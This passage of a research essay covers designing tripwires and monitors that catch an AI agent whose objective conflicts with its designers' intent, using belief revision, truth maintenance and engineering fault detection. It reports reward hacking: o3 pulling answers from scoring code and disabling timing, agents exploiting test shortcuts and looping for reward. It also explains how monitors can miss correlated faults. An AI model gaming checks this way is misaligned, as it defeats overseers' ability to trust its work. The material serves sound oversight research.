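Tracing the justifications in this way is called dependency-directed backtracking. An older method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent choice first, then the one before it, and so on until the contradiction disappears. If the agent had just picked a name for a variable, chronological backtracking would undo that choice first. Doyle's method skips that choice because the contradiction does not depend on it.

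*Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, a set of course notes from Temple University, explains that the problem solver can attach rules to nodes, and that a standard rule notifies it when a contradiction becomes true. This mechanism suits a tripwire well, since engineers could use it to put the plan on hold at step 4, then shut the agent down if step 6 selects C.

### De Kleer's version and the three retractions

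Doyle's system works with one set of assumptions at a time. It has to change the labels and work through the consequences again to show what would follow if a different assumption were at fault. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system keeps track of all the alternatives at once.

The lecture slides for TU Wien's *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems* define the main terms of an assumption-based truth maintenance system. An environment is a set of assumptions, and a nogood is an environment known to be inconsistent, meaning that a contradiction follows from it. Each node's label lists the consistent environments from which that node follows. The system needs to store only the smallest environments and nogoods, because adding assumptions to a nogood cannot make it consistent.

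For the coding agent, C, B and R give eight environments, from the empty set to all three together. The statement "the designers would accept the rigged comparison" has the label {C, B}. The statement "the objective is wrong" has the label {B, R}. The full set {C, B, R} is a nogood, and the other seven environments are consistent. Removing one assumption from the nogood leaves one of three environments:

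| Belief the agent gives up | What remains | What the agent concludes | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: the objective is correct | {B, R} | The objective ranks a plan the designers would reject above one they would accept. | Shut down |
| B: the rigged comparison scores best | {C, R} | The planner made a mistake. | Score the plans again |
| R: the designers would reject it | {C, B} | The agent misjudged its designers. | Continue |

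The conflict could have any of three explanations. The planner might have overlooked that a rigged comparison crashes the test program, which would then report no passes. Scoring the plans again would correct this, and the honest repair might then score highest. Or the designers might be testing their own security and have asked for the comparison to be rigged, in a message the agent had not connected with this task. In that case the agent can go ahead. The objective is at fault only if neither explanation holds.

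The nogood contains no information about which explanation is right. It is an unordered set, and dropping either R or C would leave the truth maintenance system equally consistent.

The example took it as given that the designers would accept the honest repair. If that is an assumption too, the nogood has four members, and the agent could instead conclude that it has found no acceptable plan. It should then ask for help, since the task may be the problem. An AGM agent could also give up the rule that a correct objective ranks an acceptable plan first. De Kleer's system prevents this because it stores the rule as a justification and can retract only assumptions. To prevent it in AGM, designers could use what Makinson called screened revision, which makes a set of core beliefs immune to revision, and include the rule in that set.

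Repeated conflicts give the agent a better reason to suspect its objective. If similar conflicts arise in five tasks with different plans, giving up the assumption that the objective is correct resolves all five, while keeping it requires a separate mistake about the planner or the designers in each task. Engineers diagnose faulty devices in the same way, by looking for one component that explains several conflicts. But five conflicts are no better evidence than one if the same mistake caused them all, such as a false belief that the designers object to any change to a test.

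### Fixing and protecting the ranking

In their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) note that AGM requires a ranking but offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. For a tripwire, the designers have to supply the ranking. A reasonable policy would be to score the plans again and check R against the designers' actual instructions. If B and R both hold up under these checks, C should rank below them, so the agent gives up C and the tripwire fires.

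The ranking should not let an agent keep its objective merely because giving it up would mean giving up many other beliefs. Doyle criticized strict rankings as inflexible, using the example of an agent that must choose between its top belief and a thousand others that are almost as valuable. A strict ranking keeps the one and discards the thousand. This is a poor rule for a database but an advantage here, because an agent could easily have a thousand beliefs that depend on its objective being correct.

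If C and R rank equally and both rank below B, an AGM agent gives up both and is left with no opinion about whether the objective is correct. The tripwire should therefore fire when the agent stops believing C, even if the agent does not believe that C is false.

Inspecting the agent's current beliefs will not reveal its ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Two coding agents with identical beliefs could differ in the same way, so that one would shut down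 and the other, in the same situation, would revise its beliefs about its designers.

An agent's ranking can change while its beliefs stay the same, so designers could not tell from a log of its beliefs that R had dropped to the bottom. They should keep the ranking somewhere the agent cannot edit and test it with staged conflicts. They should not make R immune to revision, since the agent can be wrong about people and needs to be able to learn that. A protected ranking also does not help if the agent has already revised its view of its designers' intent to fit the objective, because R then never applies.

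### The cost of looking for contradictions

Checking beliefs for consistency can be extremely slow. With 30 independent yes-or-no statements, there are more than a billion combinations of true and false, and in the worst case a program may have to rule out nearly all of them. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, which means computer scientists expect the worst-case time to grow exponentially with the number of statements. De Kleer's system has a similar problem, since 20 assumptions give 1,048,576 environments.

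A tripwire can avoid most of this computation because it looks for only one kind of contradiction. For each plan, it checks whether C, B and R are all IN, which takes almost no time. Deriving R takes much longer. A plan may be unacceptable only because of a consequence twenty steps away, and a check that stops after five steps will miss it.

First-order logic, which adds statements about "all" and "some" objects, has a more fundamental limit, because no algorithm can decide for every set of first-order sentences whether it is consistent. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't. A tripwire with a deadline therefore can't treat an unsuccessful search as proof that there is no conflict. Doyle noted that the entrenchment ranking has the same problem, because it has to respect implications between beliefs, and a program sometimes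 cannot tell whether one belief implies another.

Inconsistent beliefs also affect what an agent can safely infer, because in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If the agent believes that its objective is correct, it can infer that either its objective is correct or the shutdown code is broken. If it also believes that its objective is not correct, it can infer that the shutdown code is broken. It could use the same steps to infer that the shutdown code works.

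De Kleer's system stops a contradiction from being used to prove arbitrary conclusions by never reasoning from a nogood, a set of assumptions known to be inconsistent. Paraconsistent logics do this by changing the rules of inference. In some of them, a sentence can be both true and false. If "the objective is correct" is both, then "the objective is correct or the shutdown code is broken" is true even when the shutdown code works, so the agent can't conclude that the code is broken. But this also blocks ordinary reasoning by elimination, which a tripwire needs to rule out planner errors and mistakes in the agent's picture of its designers before attributing the conflict to the objective. De Kleer's approach therefore seems the better fit.

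Logicians have also proposed ways to measure how inconsistent a set of beliefs is. One can count the minimal contradictory subsets, or find the smallest number of beliefs an agent must drop to restore consistency. Another measure is the highest probability that an agent could coherently assign to every belief in the set. At least one of C, B and R must be false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, and they cannot all have a probability above 2/3. For a nogood with a hundred members the limit is 99%, so by this measure a large nogood is a milder inconsistency than a small one.

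These measures are of little use for setting the tripwire's threshold because they depend on the structure of the beliefs, not on how strongly the designers would object. A plan the designers would find slightly annoying and a plan to drug everyone produce the same three-member nogood. The conflict score distinguishes the two plans if their acceptance estimates differ.

The logical version also has a hidden threshold. The agent starts with an acceptance estimate of 0.02 for the rigged comparison, and someone has to decide how low an estimate must be before the system records R, the belief that the designers would reject the plan. With a cutoff of 0.05, this plan produces a contradiction, but a plan with an estimate of 0.06 does not.

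### Why giving up the belief doesn't change the goal

Even if belief revision succeeds and the agent gives up the correctness assumption, its planner will still rank the rigged comparison first, because AGM changes the agent's beliefs and the objective is not one of them.

This restriction is curious, since AGM grew partly out of work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes to legal codes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who later applied the theory to norms had to modify it considerably. One model of legislation had to represent time explicitly to handle retroactive laws. With some modifications, the theory can also handle preferences, if the belief set K contains sentences such as "p is at least as good as q". An agent can then adopt a new preference and drop old ones that are inconsistent with it.

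But no AGM postulate leads from "my designers prefer the honest repair" to "I prefer the honest repair", so Bensinger's point about the genie still holds.

Truth maintenance offers a partial solution, because its nodes don't have to represent beliefs. Doyle observed in 1983 that the method applies to "all sorts of mental structures". Designers could create a node for permission to carry out the current plan and make C part of its only justification. When C goes OUT, the permission also goes OUT, although the objective is unchanged. This works only if the agent can't act without the permission and nothing else can justify that permission.

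AGM also lacks a good account of R. The theory has only one agent and, as Camargo (2026) explains in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, leaves out that agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the postulates to several agents with beliefs about one another, but they report that there is still no established theory for revising the models researchers use to represent such beliefs. R is also a conditional about what the designers would think if they understood the plan. Gärdenfors proved that the most natural way of adding such conditionals to the theory conflicts with a set of plausible revision postulates.

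A practical tripwire would therefore treat R as a single sentence with no internal structure and leave the reasoning behind R to the world model. If the agent is a language model, that reasoning happens inside a neural network, which doesn't have the nodes and justifications of a truth maintenance system.

### How language models handle withdrawn support

A truth maintenance system keeps a conclusion as long as at least one justification for it remains. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They gave ten openly available models some evidence and a question, then withdrew part of the evidence and asked the question again. The remaining evidence still supported the original answer in half the cases and required a different one in the other half.

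In the simplest task, the model had to choose among three candidates, picking the one with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After it answered, the researchers withdrew the priority. If the chosen candidate also had the highest score, the answer should have stayed the same. The other tasks, taken from existing tests, were tracking where a person has moved (bAbI) and deciding whether a statement follows from a set of premises (FOLIO and ProofWriter). Each task had at least 1,000 test examples.

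The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. "Reasoned" means that the model wrote a brief reason before its second answer.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, reasoned | Should change, reasoned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
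| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

On the candidate task, the models on average abandoned a correct answer more than half the time, although the evidence for it was still available to them. In a comparison of five of the models, Llama-3.1-8B kept 91.1% of the answers it should have kept, while Qwen3-14B kept only 17.1%.

The results on FOLIO and ProofWriter are harder to interpret because whenever the correct answer changes, it changes to "Unknown". A model that says "Unknown" after any withdrawal would look good at changing its answers and bad at keeping them, without having reconsidered anything. The candidate task doesn't have this flaw, so it is the best evidence that the models confuse losing one reason for a conclusion with losing the conclusion itself.

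Instructions helped only slightly. Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on answers they should have kept by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful. Further training on each task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points. However, training on the candidate task improved accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2.0 to 6.0 points, so the models may mostly have learned patterns specific to that task.

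A coding agent with this habit could set off its own tripwire for no reason. Suppose it believes its objective is correct because a designer said so and because the designers have accepted a year of its repairs. If the designer withdraws the statement, the agent may stop believing its objective is correct, even though the accepted repairs are still good evidence that it is. The errors on bAbI suggest the opposite risk, that an agent will fail to update its view of what the designers want after they withdraw an instruction.

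The largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models, so the error rates may not carry over to them. None of the tasks involved an objective or a designer's wishes. Still, there is little reason to make a language model keep track of its own justifications when a 1979 program can do it reliably. Park and colleagues suggest that external memory and symbolic reasoning may help by making the dependencies explicit. In a tripwire, the model would supply the acceptance estimates, and a separate program would store the assumptions, find the nogoods and apply the designers' ranking.

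## Fault detection in engineering and what carries over

A truth maintenance system either accepts a statement or doesn't. A tripwire starts from numerical acceptance estimates, and nearly all of them will be slightly off. Engineers who monitor aircraft have the same problem. A speed sensor almost never gives exactly the expected reading, so they have to decide how large a mismatch indicates a failure.

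They predict the reading from a model of the aircraft and subtract the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the residual:

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

Here y(t) is the reading at time t and ŷ(t) is the prediction. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Further comparisons then narrow down which part is faulty, a step engineers call isolation. Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, splits the work into generating residuals and interpreting them. Errors in the model of the aircraft mainly harm the first stage. In the second stage, designers trade speed against accuracy, because a rule that reacts quickly to failures also reacts to noise.

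The conflict score can serve as a tripwire's residual, the gap between a predicted value and a measured one. If the objective is correct, the plan it selects should be about as acceptable as the best plan available, so the best plan's acceptance estimate is the prediction and the selected plan's estimate is the measurement. For the coding agent that prefers to rig its test comparison, the gap is 0.88.

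Sensor noise averages out to roughly zero, but the conflict score can't be negative. A healthy agent will sometimes pick a plan slightly less acceptable than the best one, so its average score will be a little above zero.

### Redundancy

A monitor can predict a reading only if it has another source of information about the same quantity. The simplest source is a second sensor of the same kind, which gives the residual y₁(t) − y₂(t). But duplicate sensors add hardware, and with only two, a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong.

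Analytical redundancy uses a known relation between different measurements instead. An aircraft's velocity v and acceleration a, for example, satisfy a parity relation, an equation that holds as long as every sensor in it works:

v(t) − v(t−1) − Δ·a(t−1) = 0

Here Δ is the time between readings. When the monitor puts real readings into the left side, the result is the residual.

An observer, which Chow calls a filter, keeps a running estimate v̂ of the velocity and corrects it by a fraction L of each residual:

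r(t) = v(t) − v̂(t)

v̂(t+1) = v̂(t) + Δ·a(t) + L·r(t)

Suppose the speed sensor starts reading 5 metres per second too high and stays that way. The parity residual is 5 for one step and then returns to zero, because the bias in each reading cancels the bias in the one before it. With L = 0.5, the observer's residual is 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, as the faulty readings pull the estimate toward them. Chow also describes predicting the velocity from the accelerometer alone after one initial speed reading. The residual from this method stays at 5, but accelerometer errors build up in the prediction, so the monitor has to reset the prediction from time to time.

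A system's belief about its designers' intent could behave like the observer. If the coding agent rigs a test and nobody complains because nobody noticed, its world model may learn that the designers tolerate rigging. The acceptance estimate then rises and the conflict score falls, although the agent is still rigging tests. Designers could prevent this by computing the score from a copy of the world model saved before deployment, much like predicting from the accelerometer alone. The copy would go out of date as the designers changed their minds, so they would have to reset it by telling it what they now want.

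Chow's advice on choosing relations is also useful here. Velocity and acceleration are related in two ways. Acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, and it also depends on aerodynamic forces, which vary with speed. Engineers know the first relation exactly and the second only from rough measurements, so a monitor built on the first gives fewer misleading residuals. Chow expressed this choice as an optimization problem in which the designer picks the relation with the smallest worst-case error. Chow and Willsky later presented the same approach in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*.

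Beliefs about what people want are much more like the aerodynamics, because no law connects a plan to the designers' approval. But some of these beliefs are safer to rely on than others. For example, the belief that designers want a test to be able to fail is a better basis for a tripwire than a guess about which programming style they prefer.

### The cumulative sum test

A threshold on single residuals wastes information, because several mildly suspicious readings in a row can be stronger evidence than one large reading. The cumulative sum test, which dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page, adds them up:

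S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − k)

The sum S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds h. Subtracting the allowance k at each step makes ordinary residuals lower the sum. The floor at zero keeps the sum from becoming negative during a long quiet period, which would delay a later alarm.

With k = 0.3 and h = 1, four successive conflict scores might give:

| Step | Conflict score r | Calculation | S |
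|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.3 | 1.2 |

The alarm comes at the fourth step.

At each step, one version of the test adds a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the reading is after the change than before it. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) explains that this sum tends to fall before a change and rise afterwards, and that the test is optimal if the probability distributions before and after the change are known. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the ratio is proportional to r minus the midpoint between their averages. An allowance of 0.3 would therefore suit an agent whose score averages 0.1 normally and 0.5 when its objective is wrong. After such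 a change, S would rise by about 0.2 per step and reach 1 in roughly five steps.

Nobody knows what distribution of conflict scores a wrong objective will produce, so this optimality isn't guaranteed for a tripwire. *Trivium* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee that covers only changes that shift the monitored statistic by a minimum amount or more. The bound on the expected delay is inversely proportional to that minimum. In the example, an agent with a steady score of 0.25 would never set off the alarm, because each step subtracts more than it adds.

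The test is also poorly suited to detecting a single disastrous plan. One score of 0.88 raises S from 0 to only 0.58. If the agent follows every such plan with two perfectly acceptable ones, S returns to zero each time. This may be tolerable for small edits to a program, but it would be disastrous for the happiness machine to carry out the drip even once. A tripwire should therefore have a second threshold for individual scores, and use the sum to catch milder conflicts that persist.

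Choosing k raises another problem. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies the test to groups of AI agents, sets k to the statistic's normal average plus a margin. This works when a healthy system develops a fault, but an objective learned in training may be wrong from the start. If designers measured the "normal" average on an agent whose scores already averaged 0.5, they might set k at 0.6 and never see an alarm. They should measure the average on tasks in which people have checked the plans.

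The same paper adjusts the threshold h automatically to hold the long-run rate of false alarms at a chosen level. Its printed update rule has the comparison backwards, so the threshold would rise after every step without an alarm. Even a corrected rule would be risky in a tripwire, because it would treat all the alarms from a constant conflict as false and gradually raise the threshold.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the cumulative sum test to find the step at which a language model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident. For deployed models, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a change may come from the users' prompts, the documents the model retrieves, its tools or the model itself. An alarm therefore shows only that something has changed, and the tripwire still needs a way to identify the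 cause.

### Diagnosis from conflicts

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, treats isolation as a problem in logic. An engineer describes how each component behaves if it is not abnormal, and writes AB(c) for "component c is abnormal". A conflict set is a group of components that cannot all be working. In symbols, {c₁, …, cₙ} is a conflict set if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₙ)}

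is inconsistent, where SD is the description of the system and OBS is what the engineer has observed. A conflict set is thus a nogood in which every assumption has the form "this part works". Reiter took the concept from a 1976 paper on electronic circuits by Johan de Kleer, who later built the assumption-based truth maintenance system.

A diagnosis is a set of faulty components that explains the observations and contains no unnecessary members. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set includes at least one member of every conflict set, and it is minimal if removing any of its members would leave some conflict set unrepresented.

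One of Reiter's examples is a device with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier receives 3 and 2, so it should produce 6. A1 adds the results of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3. Both adders should produce 12, but A1 produces 10.

M1, M2 and A1 therefore cannot all be working. Neither can M1, M3, A1 and A2: if M3 and A2 work, M2 must have produced 6, and then A1 should have produced 12. There are four diagnoses:

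- M1 is faulty.
- A1 is faulty.
- M2 and M3 are both faulty.
- M2 and A2 are both faulty.

More measurements can separate the possible explanations. If the engineer finds that M1 produced 6, A1 becomes the only single component that could explain the error, though both two-part explanations remain possible. A later note co-written by Smith and Wilkerson showed that Reiter's search procedure could miss some diagnoses, and corrected the procedure. A tripwire with three or four parts could check every combination instead.

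Cordier, Dague and colleagues applied this method and the control engineers' method to the same device in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*. The engineers' method uses three redundancy relations. The first predicts A1's output from the inputs to M1 and M2, the second predicts A2's output from the inputs to M2 and M3, and the third predicts the difference between the two outputs. Each relation has a support, which is the set of components the engineer assumed were working normally when deriving it. When the outputs are 10 and 12, the first and third relations fail, and their supports are Reiter's two conflict sets.

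The two methods can still reach different diagnoses. Control engineers usually assume that a faulty part makes every relation involving it fail. Since the second relation holds, they rule out faults in M2, M3 and A2, which leaves M1, A1 or both. Reiter's method keeps the possibility that M2 produced 4 and M3 produced 8, so that their errors cancelled in A2. Cordier and colleagues call the engineers' assumption exoneration, which includes assuming that faults never compensate for one another. Their longer paper, *Conflicts Versus Analytical Redundancy Relations*, proves the equivalence of the two approaches and gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for it. Travé-Massuyès and Escobet (2019) explain in *BRIDGE* that the diagnoses agree if engineers drop exoneration and have a complete enough set of relations.

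This equivalence is convenient for a tripwire because engineers can work out the relations in advance, so the running monitor only has to do arithmetic. It can then pass the support of each failed relation to a truth maintenance system as a nogood.

### One fault on both sides

Reiter prefers diagnoses with a single fault because components normally fail independently, which makes two simultaneous failures much less likely than one. Assuming independence is often reasonable in an aircraft, since a speed sensor works the same way whatever destination the autopilot is set to.

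A neural network gives no such assurance. The policy, the part of the network that chooses actions, may share weights with the network's belief about what the designers want. Suppose training accidentally rewards the coding agent for rigging tests. The resulting weight changes make rigging more likely, but they may also raise the agent's estimated probability that the designers would accept a rigged test from 0.02 to 0.90, which brings the conflict score down to zero. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as when two speed sensors give the same wrong reading because they share a faulty power supply.

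Reiter's logic can represent one fault causing another, with the rule AB(c₁) → AB(c₂). But the diagnosis still lists both components, so it looks more complicated than one that lists a single component. Reiter notes that de Kleer and Brian Williams also calculated the probability of each diagnosis. That works better here, because one bad training run can make two faults almost as likely as one.

The tripwire depends on its two readings being independent, which is where the analogy with sensors is weakest. Engineers can easily calculate the residual, or difference, between two readings from a neural network, but they have to establish that independence separately. Saving an early copy of the world model helps only if the fault arises later. A more direct remedy is to keep a statement of the designers' intent outside the network.

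### An outside record of intent

In November 2026, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft proposed such a record for AI agents, called an Intent Profile, in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*. It draws on the organization's policies, the responsibilities of the agent's role, and the developers' instructions and configuration, in that order of precedence if they conflict. The profile lists the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, rules for tools and data, and prohibited behaviour. It excludes the user's request because a request may be mistaken or malicious.

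The researchers first tested whether the profile helps a language model sort requests into legitimate, out of scope, abusive and malicious. They used 887 synthetic examples involving 35 agents and measured performance with F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the four categories. The model scored 43% with no information about the agent, 45% with the original policies and configuration, and 79% with the profile. On out-of-scope requests, it scored 8% with the original documents and 76% with the profile. Giving a monitor the designers' documents may therefore help very little until someone has turned them into explicit limits.

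A second test is closer to a tripwire, because the monitors scored what agents did. Copty and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Each monitor had to distinguish the 2,480 runs in which the attack succeeded from about 8,000 in which it failed or there was no attack. The table gives the probability that each monitor scored a random successful attack higher than a random other run, and the percentage of its alarms that were correct at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

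| What the monitor used besides the run | Ranked correctly | Correct alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 84.3% | 65.3% |
| The agent's original configuration | 89.7% | 68.4% |
| The user's request as the authorized goal (AlignmentCheck) | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| The Intent Profile | 94.9% | 75.9% |

The profile gave the best ranking, but at this threshold about a quarter of its alarms were false. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor, had a much smaller share of false alarms. The ranking is the fairer comparison because the monitors' scores were not on a common scale. Only 97 of the runs had no attack, so the results are weak evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

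The test has two larger gaps for a tripwire. First, the agents went wrong because outsiders hijacked them, and a wrong objective learned in training might leave subtler traces. Second, the agents and all the monitors ran on the same model, GPT-4o. Although the profile was outside the agent, the monitors interpreting it shared the agent's weights, so a misunderstanding built into those weights could affect both. In the first test, the researchers avoided part of this problem by using different model families to write the examples and to classify them. A tripwire should likewise use different model families for the agent and for the model that reads the record.

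The record can also be wrong. Copty and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the source documents, but not that the documents are complete or consistent, or that the profile represents them correctly. Errors in the record and the objective can have a common cause too, since the same people may write the record and choose the objective. If the happiness machine's designers never thought of a dopamine drip, their record may contain only "make people happy", which allows it. A world model that has learned about people from many sources is more likely to identify the problem. The record is most useful for things the designers thought to write down, so there is good reason to also use the world model for the rest.

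### Separating the three faults

A tripwire that has an objective, a world model and an outside record can compare each pair. Travé-Massuyès and Escobet analyse a small device with the same structure, in which three relations each involve two of three components. A single fault violates the two relations that include the faulty component and leaves the third intact.

Suppose the objective selects a plan even though an acceptable alternative is available. The world model and the record each either accept or reject the selected plan. Reiter's method then gives these diagnoses:

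| World model | Record | If one part is wrong | If two parts are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Rejects | Objective | World model and record |
| Rejects | Accepts | World model | Objective and record |
| Accepts | Rejects | Record | Objective and world model |

When both the world model and the record reject the plan, the fault is probably in the objective, and the tripwire should shut the agent down. When only the world model rejects it, the agent may have misjudged what its designers intended. For example, the coding agent might think they object to any change to a test, while the record allows changes when the specification changes. But the agent might also have noticed a danger that the record doesn't mention, so the tripwire should hold the plan until someone reviews it.

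The tripwire should also stop in the remaining case, where only the record rejects the plan. This case is the most dangerous to misread. An engineer who relied on exoneration would clear the objective and the world model because they agree, and conclude that the record is out of date. But the two would also agree after a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes both wrong. Suppose each of the three parts is wrong in 1% of tasks. If they fail independently, the objective and the world model are both wrong in only 0.01% of tasks, so a wrong record is about a hundred times more likely. If a single training fault makes both of them wrong in 0.5% of tasks, a wrong record is only about twice as likely.

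Asking a designer about the plan provides the extra measurement that would settle the matter. If the designer rejects the plan, the record was right, and the objective and the world model are both wrong. The designer needs to see the actual changes to the test files, because the agent's summary would come from the same network that is suspected of being faulty.

If all three parts accept the plan, the tripwire does not trigger, even if they are all wrong in the same way. The medical AI that wrongly predicts its drug will cure depression would still pass. Detecting that error takes an ordinary engineering residual, the difference between predicted and observed effects. The residual requires no information about anyone's intent, but it can raise an alarm only after some patients have taken the drug.

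## Asking the model whether it did what was wanted

The simplest way to learn whether a language model believes it did what its designers wanted is to ask it. Its answer, called a self-report, can be obtained without access to the model's internals, and a program can easily shut the system down if the answer is "no". However, the same network that chose the action also produces the answer, so one fault could corrupt both.

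Most of the evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high proxy reward (a score that stands in for the intended result) while failing the intended task. The coding agent that rigs its test comparison is an example. Since 2025, researchers have found many models doing this and examined the models' statements about it.

### o3 and the scoring code

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. The report describes tests of o3, then a leading OpenAI model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code computed the right answer, then checked the program's result and timed the program. o3's program searched the running scoring code for the right answer and returned it without doing any real calculation. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait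 for the processor to finish, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to "the user's intention in this task", and o3 answered "no" every time. METR itself had set the task, so the question is close to asking about the designers' intent.

The share of "yes" answers could serve as a crude acceptance estimate, which here would be zero. With only ten answers, though, a model that says "yes" a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of saying "no" every time. Repetition also measures consistency, which may differ from confidence, because a model that is 80% sure might give the same answer every time. A conflict score would also need an estimate for an honest plan.

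METR contrasts o3 with an older agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by trial and error. That agent circled one part of the course collecting points and never finished the race. It had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it had no belief about their wishes that its objective could conflict with. o3 did something other than what its users wanted, even though it could describe what that was.

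METR added four instructions to another task, one at a time, and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward-hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR expected the model to find this story contrived. These results strengthen the case for a tripwire, which could act when o3 answers that it did not do what was wanted, even if the planner ignores its instructions.

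On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR suggests that models may see its tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the ten "no" answers on the graphics task, but it could account for these cases, and METR found some tasks ambiguous even for its own reviewers. If o3 sincerely thought the shortcut was welcome, there was no conflict to detect. But a "yes" alone doesn't rule out that o3 was covering for itself, in which case a tripwire would have missed a real conflict.

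### What agents write when nobody asks

An agent's working notes can also contain evidence of what it believes. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents tables of data and asked them to write programs that predict one column from the others. Each table contained a shortcut. In one task, many rows shared a source, such as a single device, and the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could score well on the public test by looking up each source's average instead of learning to predict anything, but this failed on a hidden test with new sources.

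Two language models judged 1,258 runs and agreed that 681 of them involved reward hacking. A third, Gemini 3 Flash, then read what the agents had written during those runs and sorted it into categories.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
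| Mentioned only general worries, such as whether the result would hold on new data | 225 | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

Prasad and colleagues report that agents identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59.3% of these runs (the sum of the first two rows). Adding the third row brings the share of runs with at least some awareness to 92.4%, their broadest figure.

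Neither total measures how often an agent knew that its solution was unwanted. An agent that describes the lookup as a clever method may believe its designers will be pleased, and any careful statistician would include a general remark about new data. The 16.6% comes closest to measuring how often agents recognized a conflict, but it is probably too low, since nobody asked them directly whether they had done what was wanted, and some might have answered "no" as o3 did. The classification is also imperfect, because Gemini 3 Flash was one of the seven agents and so judged some of its own runs, and 28 of its 675 verdicts were inconsistent with its explanations.

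In half of the runs, the prompt included a rule against relying on such shortcuts and told agents to report any they suspected. This lowered the cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Prasad and colleagues also compared 238 matched pairs of runs in which the agent cheated both with and without the rule. The share of agents that questioned the method's validity in writing rose from 9.7% without the rule to 26.5% with it. So a rule that mostly fails to prevent cheating can still make the conflict easier to detect, although nearly three-quarters of the agents given the rule still did not question the method.

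### Honest mistakes

An honest self-report doesn't help when unwanted behaviour comes from misunderstanding. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in small grid worlds. The prompt showed each model a grid of symbols and listed its possible moves, but didn't state the goal. One world contained a tile that could interrupt the agent, and a hidden safety score penalized agents for avoiding it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about the highest score possible, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. After it walked onto the tile and was interrupted, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

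If asked whether it had done what was wanted, this model would probably have said "yes", and it would have been correct only by luck. In another grid, the same misunderstanding could lead to a sincere "yes" after a disaster.

In a simplified boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, much as the CoastRunners agent had done. The model mentioned the oscillation in its reasoning but carried on. The prompt had not said that the designers wanted laps, so the model could have noticed the loop without knowing that they did. When Çağatan and Zhao told a different model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without being told. They conclude that the failure isn't mainly due to an unstated goal. However, they are comparing two different models,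 and the lower score could reflect poorer navigation.

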